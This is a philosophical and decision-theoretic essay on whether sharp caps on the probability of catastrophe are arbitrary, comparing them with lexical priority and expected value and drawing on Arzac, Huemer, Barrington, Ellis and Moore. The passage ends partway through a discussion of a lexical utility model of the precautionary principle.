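# The arbitrariness objection to sharp limits on the probability of catastrophe

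## What is a cap on catastrophe probability, and why would anyone want one?

A cap on the probability of catastrophe is a rule for choosing between risky options. It forbids every option whose probability of catastrophe exceeds a stated number, and picks the most beneficial of the rest. Engineers, investors and regulators already use rules of this form, though the outcome they limit is often milder than a catastrophe. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) lists typical tolerances: structural engineers want failure probabilities below one in ten thousand for critical infrastructure, grid operators aim for roughly the same figure for a loss of supply, and financial institutions keep default rates below one in a thousand.

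Critics object that a sharp cap is arbitrary, and people disagree about how serious the objection is. It may show that the cap fails as a middle path between putting safety before everything else and weighing safety like any other consideration. Or it may only reveal a trade-off that anyone who sets a cap has already made.

In symbols, let x be an option, B(x) its benefit, p(x) its probability of catastrophe and t the stated number. The cap is then:

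maximise B(x) subject to p(x) ≤ t

The rule treats catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not, with no degrees in between. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, gives an investor's version, in which B is expected wealth and the cap applies to the probability of "ruin", a fall in wealth below some survival level. If several options do equally well under the cap, Arzac's investor takes the one with the lowest probability of ruin.

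A cap makes no difference if the most beneficial option has a probability of catastrophe below t, since the decision maker would have chosen that option anyway. The cap is *binding* when it rules out the most beneficial option and so changes the choice. A cap can also be too strict for any option to satisfy. In one of Arzac's examples, an investor divides money between two risky assets, and no portfolio has a probability of ruin below 0.35, so a stricter cap rules out every portfolio.

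### Heating oil

Operations researchers call such a rule a chance constraint and trace it to work that *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out as a general method. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) describes how it began. Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. The company's policy was to supply everyone, but some cold spells would produce more demand than it could possibly meet, as had already happened several times. The planners first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant preparing for a clairvoyant and malevolent winter. That seemed the wrong way to model weather. They wanted a rule that would hold almost all the time, so they required the plan to meet a condition with at least some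 probability α. In the notation above, t = 1 − α.

Economists had proposed similar rules a little earlier. In *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*, Atwood, Watts and colleagues describe a family of "safety-first" rules for farmers and investors. Roy's rule, from 1952, minimises the probability that income falls below a critical level. Telser's rule, from *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), maximises expected income subject to a limit on that probability, which is effectively a cap.

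The cap takes its form from the Standard Oil case, but that case gives no guidance on where to set t. When Standard Oil ran short, extraordinary measures from outside the company eased the crisis, and nobody can count on such help after a catastrophe.

### Three rules and three options

The cap has two rivals, and the three rules are easiest to compare on the same choice. Suppose a government can approve one of three versions of a new technology, with benefits measured in billions of dollars.

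*Lexical priority* means ranking options first by their probability of catastrophe and using benefit only to break ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Expected value* means benefit minus the probability of catastrophe times the loss L it would cause, or B(x) − p(x)L. The table sets L at 100,000, or 100 trillion dollars. The cap t is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

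| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit | Expected value | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.000001 | 10 | 9.9 | Lexical priority |
| Middle | 0.000099 | 40 | 30.1 | Cap at 0.0001 |
| Bold | 0.000101 | 60 | 49.9 | Expected value |

Lexical priority favors Safe, regardless of the benefits, because its one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe is the lowest available. The cap rules out Bold, whose probability of catastrophe exceeds the limit by one in a million, and then favors Middle over Safe because its benefit is 40 rather than 10. Expected value favors Bold because its benefit is 20 greater than Middle's, while its expected loss from catastrophe is only 0.2 greater (10.1 rather than 9.9).

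### Why the two rivals repel people

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, defines lexical priority as the view that some considerations can never be outweighed by others, however much one multiplies the others. The view is attractive when outcomes are certain. *Moral priorities under risk (2020)* gives the standard kind of case, that nobody should sacrifice a person's life for the trivial pleasures of other people, however many of them there are.

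The same idea becomes very expensive under risk. If we add a fourth option to the table, Timid, with a catastrophe probability of 0.0000009 and no benefit, lexical priority requires the government to choose it over Safe. The government then gives up 10 billion dollars to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million, a reduction worth 10 million dollars at the loss assumed above. It would also have to give up 10 trillion dollars, since under this rule no benefit can justify any increase in risk.

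A stricter rule than lexical priority forbids any act with a nonzero chance of the bad outcome. Huemer points out that almost any act has some probability of, say, breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute ban on promise-breaking would forbid everything. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the paralysis problem. Lexical priority avoids it by ranking options, since some option always ranks highest. Lee-Stronach defends a lexical rule for moral wrongs, arguing that the good an act does may lose its moral value if the agent does wrong to bring it about. But Lee-Stronach also grants that under such a rule the slightest prospect of doing right takes priority over any prospect of doing good, however certain. The defence depends on the wrongness of an agent's acts, and it is much less clear that it applies to the mere probability of an event.

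Maximizing expected value fails in the opposite direction. Suppose a fifth option, Reckless, has an even chance of catastrophe and a benefit of 60,000. Its expected value is 60,000 minus 50,000, or 10,000, about two hundred times that of Bold, so the government would choose Reckless. However large the finite loss L, the rule accepts any probability of catastrophe, including certainty, if the benefit is large enough.

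Defenders can reply that L was too small, and that a real catastrophe costs far more than 100 trillion dollars. Raising L does change the verdict, but it creates another problem. *Exceeding Expectations (2018)* discusses a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who works on existential risk. If there is even a one percent chance of a future with 10^52 happy lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. With stakes that large, the smallest reduction in risk outweighs every ordinary benefit, and a decision maker who follows expected value behaves almost exactly like one who follows lexical priority. *Exceeding Expectations* uses the term "Pascalian fanaticism" for the general pattern in which minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs determine the decision.

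### Why the cap looks like a principled compromise

The cap still selects Middle when all five options are available. Timid is permitted but loses to Middle because it brings no benefit. Reckless is forbidden, and would be even if its benefit were a thousand times larger. The cap avoids the excesses of its two rivals by combining features of both. Like lexical priority, it lets no benefit justify more risk above the cap, but below the cap the decision maker can pursue benefits without giving them up for tiny gains in safety.

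Another argument for a cap is that an agent has to refuse to trade more risk for more benefit at some point. *Absolutist AI (2023)*, which proposes a modified lexical rule for AI agents, notes that if value could always justify increased risk, the agent would simply be maximising expected value. Anyone who finds the Reckless verdict intolerable therefore needs a point beyond which more benefit no longer justifies more risk, and a number is the plainest way to set one.

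A cap also has a practical advantage, which is that the government can apply it without estimating the loss from a catastrophe. Expected value requires that estimate, and the choice of option may depend on it. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 100,000, the expected values are 9 for Safe, −59 for Middle and −41 for Bold, so the option with the highest expected value changes from Bold to Safe. The cap's choice stays the same because L does not appear in the rule, which uses only the probabilities, the benefits and t.

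"Compromise" is a loose word for what the cap does. At the higher loss in the same figures, the cap is more permissive than expected value, allowing Middle where expected value requires Safe. A dispute over the safety of a particle collider had the same structure. Physicists had put an upper bound on the probability that an experiment would cause a global catastrophe, and the bound looked negligible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* multiplied it by the number of people who would die, and argued that if the certain loss of the resulting number of lives would be unacceptable, then so would a risk at the bound. The leader of the panel that produced the bound thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His attitude is close to that of someone who uses a cap, and in this case it was less cautious than the expected-value argument.

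There is some weak evidence that people outside universities reason in the cap's general style. Atwood and colleagues cite a survey of 149 agricultural producers in twelve American states, whose organisers thought many of the producers' answers could be interpreted as substantial safety-first considerations. But safety-first covers Roy's rule as well as Telser's, and a farmer who fears bankruptcy may just count it as a very bad outcome, without capping its probability.

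### A cap is not a de minimis rule

A *de minimis* rule tells the decision maker to ignore risks that are small enough, whereas a cap forbids actions whose probability of catastrophe is above some limit. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) describes a version of the rule, due to Peterson, that applies to any risk whose probability falls below some threshold, however severe the outcome. The usual thresholds are one in a hundred thousand or one in a million, according to the glossary entry *risk de minimis* from IUPAC, the international chemists' union.

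People confuse the two because the same number can be used for either, and American regulators have used one in a million for both. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, reports that the Food and Drug Administration licensed certain carcinogenic food additives so that a heavy consumer's added lifetime cancer risk was no greater than one in a million, which is a cap. The Environmental Protection Agency's criteria for old waste sites required no clean-up if the added risk was below one in a million, which is a de minimis rule. Both figures concern the risk to one individual, not the risk of a global catastrophe. Adler defines de minimis more broadly than this report does. His definition covers any procedure in which it matters whether a probability is above or below a low threshold, including "permit below the level, otherwise ban", so a cap with a low t would count as a de minimis test.

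The narrower usage is worth keeping because a cap and a de minimis rule can lead to different choices. A de minimis rule only determines which risks to ignore, so it must be combined with another rule to choose an option. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* considers combining it with expected value by rounding very low probabilities down to zero, then maximising expected value over what is left. With a threshold of 0.0001, Safe and Middle in the table count as having no risk and score their full benefits, 10 and 40. Bold's risk is over the threshold, so it still counts, and Bold scores 49.9. Bold therefore has the highest score, but the cap forbids it.

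Combining the de minimis rule with lexical priority gives a rule much closer to a cap. Safe and Middle both count as having zero risk, so the government chooses Middle for its greater benefit. *Absolutist AI* discusses a rule of this type, which it calls the discounting approach, under which an agent must take the smallest available risk once the risks are too great to ignore. The rule still differs from a cap when every option's risk is above 0.0001, because the cap would then permit none of the options, while the discounting rule would require the government to take the least dangerous one.

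### The objection

The arbitrariness objection makes two charges against the cap.

One objection concerns the jump at the line. Middle has 99 chances in a million of ending in catastrophe, which the decision maker treats as no obstacle, while Bold has 101, which no benefit can make up for. Critics say that a difference of two chances in a million cannot matter so much. As Arzac points out, under a fixed cap no increase in expected wealth can compensate for a small increase in the permitted probability of ruin. Huemer adds a related worry, that a threshold may permit each of two acts yet forbid doing both.

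The other charge is that obeying a cap puts a hidden price on safety. A government that obeys the cap turns down Bold for Middle, and so gives up 20 billion dollars to avoid two chances in a million of catastrophe. Critics say this choice reveals an *implied exchange rate* between benefit and catastrophe, known in mathematics as a Lagrange multiplier. If the critics are right, a binding cap involves the weighing it was meant to avoid, and the government has put a figure on catastrophe without stating it. Arzac notes that proponents of chance constraints admit that the final choice of the permitted probability may depend on how it trades off against expected wealth.

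## What exactly is arbitrary about a sharp cap?

Someone who calls a cap arbitrary could mean any of four things:

- The place of the line has no justification. Why one in 10,000 and not one in 5,000?
- The jump at the line is out of proportion. Middle passes and Bold fails, although the two are almost equally dangerous.
- The unit is open. One in 10,000 per act, per year and per organisation are three different rules, and the number alone does not tell anyone which to follow.
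- The event is open. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as the catastrophe, and an option's probability depends on that decision.

If someone found a perfect justification for the number, and every reasonable person agreed that the limit should be one in 10,000, the complaint about where the limit is placed would disappear. The complaints about the unit and the event would remain, but a longer justification could answer them too. It could show, for example, that the limit should be one in 10,000 per country per year for any event that kills a tenth of the population.

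The complaint about the jump is different, because no argument about where to put the line can answer it. A reason to prefer a line at 0.0001 to one at 0.0002 doesn't show that crossing a line should matter more than every possible benefit.

### The jump has two sides

Most critics look at the step from Middle to Bold, where an extra two chances in a million of catastrophe outweigh any benefit. But the cap also gives no weight to the extra 98 chances in a million that come with the step from Safe to Middle.

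Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives a case that shows the problem with treating all risks below a threshold alike. A clinician has a duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below one in 500,000. A normal vaccine dose has a one in 100 million chance of being defective and killing the patient. The clinician stirs in a chemical that turns the dose bright pink and raises the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so a clinician who ignores them has no reason to prefer the normal dose, which is absurd.

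Barrington makes this objection to rules that round small probabilities down to zero, but a cap does only slightly better. Under Arzac's version, which breaks ties by choosing the lowest probability of ruin, the clinician would pick the normal dose. If the pink dose were a cent cheaper, there would be no tie, and the clinician would pick it.

One response is to move the threshold. If we put it at one in 50 million, the pink dose is above it and the normal dose below it, and the clinician chooses correctly. Suppose a third dose then arrives, blue from cold storage, with a risk of one in a billion. For the clinician to choose blue, the threshold has to drop below one in 100 million, which makes the normal dose too risky as well. The clinician preferred the normal dose to no vaccination before the blue dose arrived and now has the opposite preference, though neither option has changed. Barrington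 concludes that nobody can adjust the threshold to the available options without reversals of this kind. A government that set its cap after seeing the options would face the same problem, so it has to fix the number in advance and accept some bad verdicts.

Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, gives weight to risks below the cap. The agent first rules out every act that carries too much risk of wrongdoing, then maximises expected value among the rest, counting each act's remaining risk against it. In the government's case, this selects Middle if the loss is 100,000, as the plain cap does. If the loss is 1,000,000, it selects Safe, whereas the plain cap would still select Middle. The cutoff remains sharp, because the filter removes Bold without considering its benefit.

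### Huemer's trilemma

A defender of the cap may reply that the jump is unpleasant but the alternatives are worse. One of the best-known arguments against thresholds, from Huemer, gives this reply some support. Huemer asks what a believer in lexical priority should do when the overriding reason has only a probability p of applying, and finds three possible answers.

On what he calls the Zero Risk Tolerance View, no benefit can outweigh the reason when p is above zero. On the Maximal Risk Tolerance View, a large enough benefit can outweigh it unless p is 1. On the Risk Threshold View, a large enough benefit can outweigh it when p is below some number t between 0 and 1, but no benefit can when p is above t.

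His main example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts are never certain of guilt or innocence, so this prohibition would rule out all punishment if it tolerated no chance that the person is innocent, and would never apply if it tolerated any chance short of certainty. That leaves a threshold, such as a rule against punishing anyone whose chance of innocence is above 5 percent.

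The same three answers are available for catastrophe. Zero tolerance rules out every option, even Timid. Maximal tolerance lets the government accept a 99 percent chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit. A cap is the threshold answer, and anyone who believes that no benefit could justify certain catastrophe will probably end up accepting a cap.

Huemer thinks the threshold answer fails too. His argument rests on a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. According to this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. Suppose a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both would set it off. This case is not a counterexample, because cutting one wire is appropriate only if the officer leaves the other alone.

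Now take two acts, A and B, each with a 0.00009 probability of causing a catastrophe. They are independent, meaning that neither affects the other's chance of causing one. The cap is 0.0001, so each act passes, and we can suppose that each is very beneficial. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.00009)² = 0.0001799919

That is about 1.8 times the limit. A government that considers A and B one at a time approves both, but a government that considers them as a package must refuse, even though both governments face the same risks.

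An applicant can exploit a sharp cap by splitting a project. Bold fails with a risk of 0.000101, but if its developers can divide it into two projects that each carry a risk of 0.0000505, both pass.

### Per act, per year, per organisation

The natural response is to cap the whole sequence of acts. Once the government has done A, it has used up 0.00009 of its allowance, and B would take it over the limit. Two Rights then holds, because B is appropriate only if the government has not done A.

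Huemer has two objections to this. In the first, he imagines a court system that punishes people only when their chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t. If t is 5 percent, that chance must be below one in 20,000, which is an extremely careful standard. Yet a million convictions at that level of risk would include about 50 innocent people. The system is therefore almost certain to punish someone innocent, and a cap on the risk of the whole sequence of convictions would require abolishing it.

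This objection is much weaker against a cap on the probability of catastrophe. People accept some wrongful convictions in order to have courts, and they want those convictions to be rare. With a global catastrophe, the concern is the chance that it *ever* happens. A hundred acts that each carry a risk of 0.00009 have a combined risk of about 0.9 percent, and ten thousand have a combined risk of about 59 percent. Anyone who thought 0.000101 was too much for Bold should be alarmed by those totals, which a cap on the whole sequence would limit and a cap on each act would not.

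It has the drawback of making the order of the acts matter. If A comes first, the government must refuse B, even if B would bring a hundred times the benefit of A. To avoid this, the government would have to know about B before approving A.

The other objection concerns whose acts count, since both answers have unattractive results. If a jury must count the risks other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises toward certainty as the number of trials grows. If each jury counts only the risks it has taken itself, one jury might convict at 95 percent confidence while another, which has already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence, needs 99 percent.

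A cap per organisation has the same problem. Ten companies that each stay at 0.00009 a year together create a risk of about 0.0009, nine times the limit of 0.0001, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. If the cap covers everyone together, a company may have to give up a project because of what a competitor did. I think that is less strange for catastrophe than for juries, since people already accept shared limits such as fishing quotas. But somebody then has to divide up the allowance, and the cap doesn't specify how.

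The choice of time period raises the same difficulty. A cap of one in 10,000 per year allows a risk of just under 1 percent over a century. A cap of one in 10,000 per century allows a risk of about one in a million per year. Two regulators could both announce a limit of one in 10,000 while one allows about a hundred times as much annual risk as the other.

Finally, we could count by victim and cap the risk to each individual, as the American rules on food additives do. Huemer tests a rule of this kind with a soldier, Joe, who can end a war in several ways, all of which would save far more lives than they would take. The rule forbids any act that gives a particular person more than a 10 percent chance of being wrongly killed. Joe could shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it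 with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of dying, so the rule forbids the shooting and allows the missile. A limit on individual risk can therefore permit an act that is certain to cause a catastrophe, if the victims are chosen at random.

Expected value largely avoids these problems. Huemer recommends a rule of that type, on which a reason that would have weight W if it certainly applied has weight p × W when it applies with probability p. At a loss of 100,000, A and B each carry an expected loss of 9, and together they carry 17.999. (The total is slightly below 18 because the catastrophe can happen only once.) It therefore makes almost no difference whether the government considers them one at a time, as a package, or as the work of two companies. So the charge about the unit counts against caps in particular,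 whatever one thinks about where the line is placed.

### What counts as the catastrophe?

The charge about the event resembles a problem that Barrington calls partition sensitivity, in which a rule's verdict depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. He describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile. Each has a duty not to kill civilians and ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's malfunctions, it will hit a building containing 100 civilians. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building containing 99 civilians or one containing 101.

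Boris faces one bad possibility, at 0.004, and is not permitted to fire. Doris faces two, at 0.002 each, and may ignore both. In the same way, any risk, however large, can be ignored if it divides into enough separate possibilities.

We might try lowering the threshold whenever the possibilities are more finely divided. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, who may fire his missile because its malfunction risk is just under 0.003. Suppose there is also a lottery in which Morris wins one of many prizes if the test goes well, and each prize is too improbable to count at the old threshold. If we lower the threshold enough to count the prizes, the malfunction counts too, so adding a benefit makes it impermissible for Morris to fire.

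As Barrington himself suggests, a cap avoids all of this if it applies to the total probability that an act leads to the bad outcome. That total is 0.004 for both Boris and Doris, so the cap treats them the same way.

But the cap needs a definition of the bad outcome, and the problem can return there. Suppose we define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 people, and set the cap at 0.003. Boris's probability of catastrophe is 0.004, so he isn't allowed to fire. Doris is allowed to, because the building with 99 people doesn't count and her probability is only 0.002. The expected number of deaths is about 0.4 in both cases. Caps on separate kinds of catastrophe have a similar weakness. A project with a 0.00009 chance of causing a pandemic and an independent 0.00009 chance of causing a nuclear war would pass a cap of 0.0001 on each, even though its combined risk is about 0.00018.

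A single definition of catastrophe also ignores how far an outcome exceeds it. Barrington imagines a car whose battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, so that a crash would make the earth uninhabitable. If the rule only caps the probability of killing someone, this car is as acceptable as an ordinary one with the same chance of a fatal crash. His Filtered Maximization avoids this by limiting expected severity. Each killing counts as −10 million, and an act fails if its probability-weighted total falls below −1,000. That allows a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person but only a minute chance of killing billions.

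This mostly answers the charge about the event, since 99 deaths and 101 deaths now count almost equally. But it requires a scale of severity that runs from one death to the end of the world, and a cap was attractive partly because it needed no such scale.

### The same quarrel over moral constraints

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar line for decades. Threshold deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless enough is at stake. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, discusses the version that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. On Moore's view, one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture, but if the number is large enough, one may, and perhaps must.

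Alexander later asked whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, and why. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes Alexander's worry as the suspicion that thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them in desperation to escape counterexamples.

The most detailed version of the charge is older. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill some number of hostages unless you murder one innocent person. Murder seems wrong if it would save one hostage, and he supposes that a threshold deontologist will allow it if it would save 400. Ellis argues that the threshold deontologist is then committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

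1. There is some number of hostages at which the murder becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number in a non-arbitrary way.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel has suggested fifty lives as a possible figure. Ellis would ask why it should be fifty. Fifty deaths are much worse than two, but this doesn't show that fifty is the cutoff. He calls appeals to good judgement "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement must be based on considerations and the threshold deontologist has not supplied any. He is almost as doubtful that there is an exact but unknown cutoff. It is hard to imagine what further fact about saving 27 people could show that 27 was the cutoff.

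Ellis traces the problem to incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for weighing the two considerations. For a deontologist, murder is wrong for reasons other than its consequences, while the reason to save the hostages comes entirely from consequences. If the two share no scale, nothing can determine the point at which one outweighs the other.

Moore replies that obligations differ in stringency and the more stringent one wins. In everyday cases the constraint prevails, and in extreme cases the consequences do. On this view, the threshold is the point where one gives way to the other, not an extra rule. He accepts that someone still has to explain stringency without begging the question.

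Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, agrees with Ellis that the two considerations are incommensurable, but replaces the single tipping point with a range. For example, murder might be wrong if it saves fewer than 50 people, permissible but optional between 50 and 100, and obligatory above that. The range begins where people's intuitions become unclear and ends where they become clear again. Since the theory is supposed to describe common-sense morality, Cook thinks averaging people's considered judgements is a principled way to find the edges, even if the answer varies between cultures.

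Ellis had already rejected this kind of answer. He thought that if everybody agreed on fifty but nobody could give a reason, the agreement would be a mystery and would settle nothing, because people have to be able to criticise the morality of their own group.

### Which replies help a cap on probability?

Moore's reply is the most promising for moral constraints, but it doesn't help the cap. If a threshold is the point where two reasons balance, the reasons are almost equal near it, so the stakes change gradually even though the verdict changes abruptly. With a threshold of 50 lives, murder would be slightly wrong if it saved 49 people and slightly right if it saved 51, and a mistake in either direction would not matter much.

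A cap doesn't change with the size of the benefit. The government refuses Bold whether its extra benefit is 20 billion dollars or 20 trillion, so the cap cannot be the point where benefit and risk balance, which would move as the benefit grew. Threshold deontologists let a constraint give way once the stakes are high enough, but a cap rules out any option that exceeds it, whatever the stakes. If Moore is right about stringency, his account supports a rule that weighs benefit against risk.

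Cook's reply applies only weakly to the charge about place. His method needs people to have clear intuitions at both ends and unclear ones in the middle, which is plausible for hostages. Most people presumably also feel that a one in ten chance of global catastrophe is too high and that one in a trillion is not worth worrying about. But these differ by a factor of a hundred billion, and probably few people have any feeling about whether one in 10,000 is better than one in 100,000. Averaging their answers would produce a number, but it might change a great deal with the wording of the question.

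Ellis is more useful to the defender of a cap than either of his critics is. He contrasts moral thresholds with speed limits. People disagree about when a driver may break a speed limit, for example to get someone with a heart attack to hospital, but the disagreement isn't arbitrary. Speed limits aim roughly to reduce the risk to life and limb, and excuses for breaking them can appeal to the same aim. Ellis thinks legislators set many cutoffs like this. The aim of a law determines a non-arbitrary range, and legislators pick an arbitrary point within it. Since nothing else favours one point over another, an arbitrary choice is all anyone could ask for.

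A cap on the probability of catastrophe is much more like a speed limit than a prohibition on murder. It has a purpose, and both the benefits it gives up and the harm it prevents are consequences. If a cap of one in ten would be reckless and a cap of one in a trillion would stop all useful activity, that purpose already rules out many possible caps, and further facts about the dangers and benefits could narrow the range. The charge that the line is drawn in an arbitrary place is therefore weaker against caps than against threshold deontology.

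This defence is not available, however, to people who want a cap because they think catastrophe and ordinary benefits cannot be weighed on one scale. They would have to compare the two to narrow the range, so Ellis's argument about incommensurability applies to them in full.

### The reply from vagueness

A related defence starts from the fact that many real distinctions have no exact boundary. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but no particular hair makes the difference. We don't conclude that baldness is an illusion. In the same way, some risks of catastrophe may be clearly tolerable and others clearly intolerable, with no exact point at which one becomes the other. A government that wants a number must then stipulate it, and there is no more reason to choose exactly 0.0001 than there would be to define baldness by an exact number of hairs.

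This reply works well for probabilities, because between any two there is always another. Ellis, by contrast, worries about whether the moral series from one hostage to 400 is continuous, and has to imagine cases between 56 and 57, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel.

He objects that a vague boundary still needs a reason. Any exact border between red and orange would be arbitrary, but wide agreement about what is red and what is orange constrains where we can put it. Without a similar constraint in ethics, he argues, it is no less arbitrary to say that the change comes "roughly between 50 and 60" than to say that it comes at 57. The purpose of a cap can provide some constraint, because it rules out limits that are plainly too loose or too strict. But it still leaves a wide range of possible limits, and having vague edges doesn't make that range narrower.

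Vagueness makes the jump harder to defend. If tolerable risks shade into intolerable ones, then 99 and 101 chances in a million have almost the same status, yet the government treats them very differently. It might still have practical reasons to commit to a stipulated line. But if it admits that the line could just as well have been at 0.0002, where Bold would pass easily, it has to explain why it would give up 10 trillion dollars to stay below 0.0001.

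## Which principles of rational choice does a sharp cap break?

Decision theorists state the complaint about the jump more exactly, using expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory starts from a few axioms about preferences. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and maximised the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A sharp cap breaks the two axioms that matter most here, continuity and independence.

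To test a cap against the axioms, we have to turn it into a ranking. Let's say that a government prefers one option to another if it would choose the first when only those two were available. A government with a cap then prefers any option within the cap to any option beyond it. If both options are within the cap, it prefers the more beneficial one.

### Continuity

Under the *continuity* axiom, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can always be outweighed. More precisely, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B despite its chance of C, and another is worse than B despite its chance of A.

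Let A be a certain benefit of 60 billion dollars, B a certain benefit of 40 billion, and C a certain catastrophe. Lexical priority fails the test because even a one in a trillion chance of C makes a gamble between A and C worse than B. The cap passes because a gamble with a 0.00005 chance of C is within the limit and has an average benefit of almost 60 billion.

The cap violates the principle when A's probability of catastrophe is exactly at the limit. Suppose A has a benefit of 60 billion and a probability of catastrophe of 0.0001, and B is Middle. The government prefers A to Middle. But any gamble between A and a certain catastrophe has a total probability of catastrophe above 0.0001, however small the added chance, so the government prefers Middle to every such gamble.

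The failure at a single point matters because the same feature makes the government refuse Bold, however large the benefit. Someone who hardly cares about wealth beyond 40 billion dollars could rationally refuse Bold too, but the other choices the cap requires rule out this explanation.

Suppose the government maximises expected utility, with some utility for each level of benefit and a loss of L if catastrophe happens. It prefers Middle (40 billion at a risk of 0.000099) to Bold (60 billion at a risk of 0.000101), so the gain from 40 to 60 billion must be worth less than two millionths of L. It would also prefer 50.01 billion at a risk of 0.000099 to 50 billion at no risk, because both are within the cap, so the gain from 50 to 50.01 billion must be worth more than 99 millionths of L. This is impossible, because the second gain is a small part of the first.

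The general result is old. Arzac credits the economist Karl Borch with observing that no utility function can represent the preferences of someone with a fixed cap.

### Independence

*Independence* is the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. If you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a gamble with some chance of A and otherwise C to a gamble with the same chance of B and otherwise C. The usual argument for it is that both gambles give you C in the same cases, so only the other cases should matter, and in those you prefer A.

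Now let C be an option called Nothing, with no risk and no benefit, and mix it half and half with Safe and with Bold:

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit (billions) | Within the cap of 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.000001 | 10 | Yes |
| Bold | 0.000101 | 60 | No |
| Half Safe, half Nothing | 0.0000005 | 5 | Yes |
| Half Bold, half Nothing | 0.0000505 | 30 | Yes |

The government prefers Safe to Bold, but it prefers the gamble on Bold to the gamble on Safe. Expected value favours Bold both times, by 49.9 to 9.9 before the mixing and by 24.95 to 4.95 after it. Lexical priority favours Safe both times. By this standard the middle path does worse than either rival, because it breaks both axioms, while expected value satisfies both and lexical priority breaks only continuity.

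Governments license projects that may never go ahead, which is a more realistic example than tossing a coin over a new technology. If Bold has an even chance of finding funding, a licence for it carries a 0.0000505 chance of catastrophe, and an agency with a cap of 0.0001 could approve it. Once Bold is funded, the probability rises to 0.000101, and the same agency would have to refuse.

The agency could avoid this by applying the cap at the last moment when it can still stop the project. It would then refuse the licence for Bold from the start, because it could foresee the breach. But it would approve a fully funded project with a risk of 0.0000505 and a benefit of 30 billion, although the two projects have the same overall chance of catastrophe and the same expected benefit.

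### What Arzac concludes

Arzac considers an investor who accepts the axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin. By a theorem of Harry Markowitz, this investor must maximise expected wealth minus a constant times the probability of ruin, which is B − pL in the terms used for the government. The investor's utility rises steadily with wealth except for one jump at the survival level. Utility therefore jumps where ruin really does change the outcome, but it does not jump at any particular probability of ruin.

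An investor like this can still be cautious. While their wealth is above the survival level, they refuse any bet that breaks even on average but could ruin them. They put at least a little money into any asset with a favourable average return, and more as their wealth grows.

So Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility theory should not fix the permitted probability of ruin in advance, because the best level depends on the investor's utility and on what the market offers. The same is true of the government's case. At a loss of 100,000, expected value favours Bold, so the cap would have to be at least 0.000101 to allow it. If Bold's benefit were 40.1 instead of 60, its expected value would be 30.0 against Middle's 30.1, and the cap would have to be lower to exclude Bold.

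This is compatible with the lesson of Barrington's pink and blue vaccine doses, that a government has to fix its threshold before it sees the options, although the two seem to conflict. Someone who adjusts a threshold to suit the options and then chooses by it runs into reversals. Following Arzac avoids them because the person chooses by expected utility, and the cap only describes the result.

### Dropping continuity for catastrophes

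Some philosophers reply that continuity is the wrong axiom for catastrophes. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed such a view in 2021 to model the precautionary principle, the idea in much environmental law that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes a model that assigns each outcome two utilities. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision maker compares options by the expected value of the first utility and uses the second only to break ties. Since the expected value of the first utility is the negative of the probability of catastrophe, the model gives lexical priority to minimizing that probability. It satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except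 continuity.

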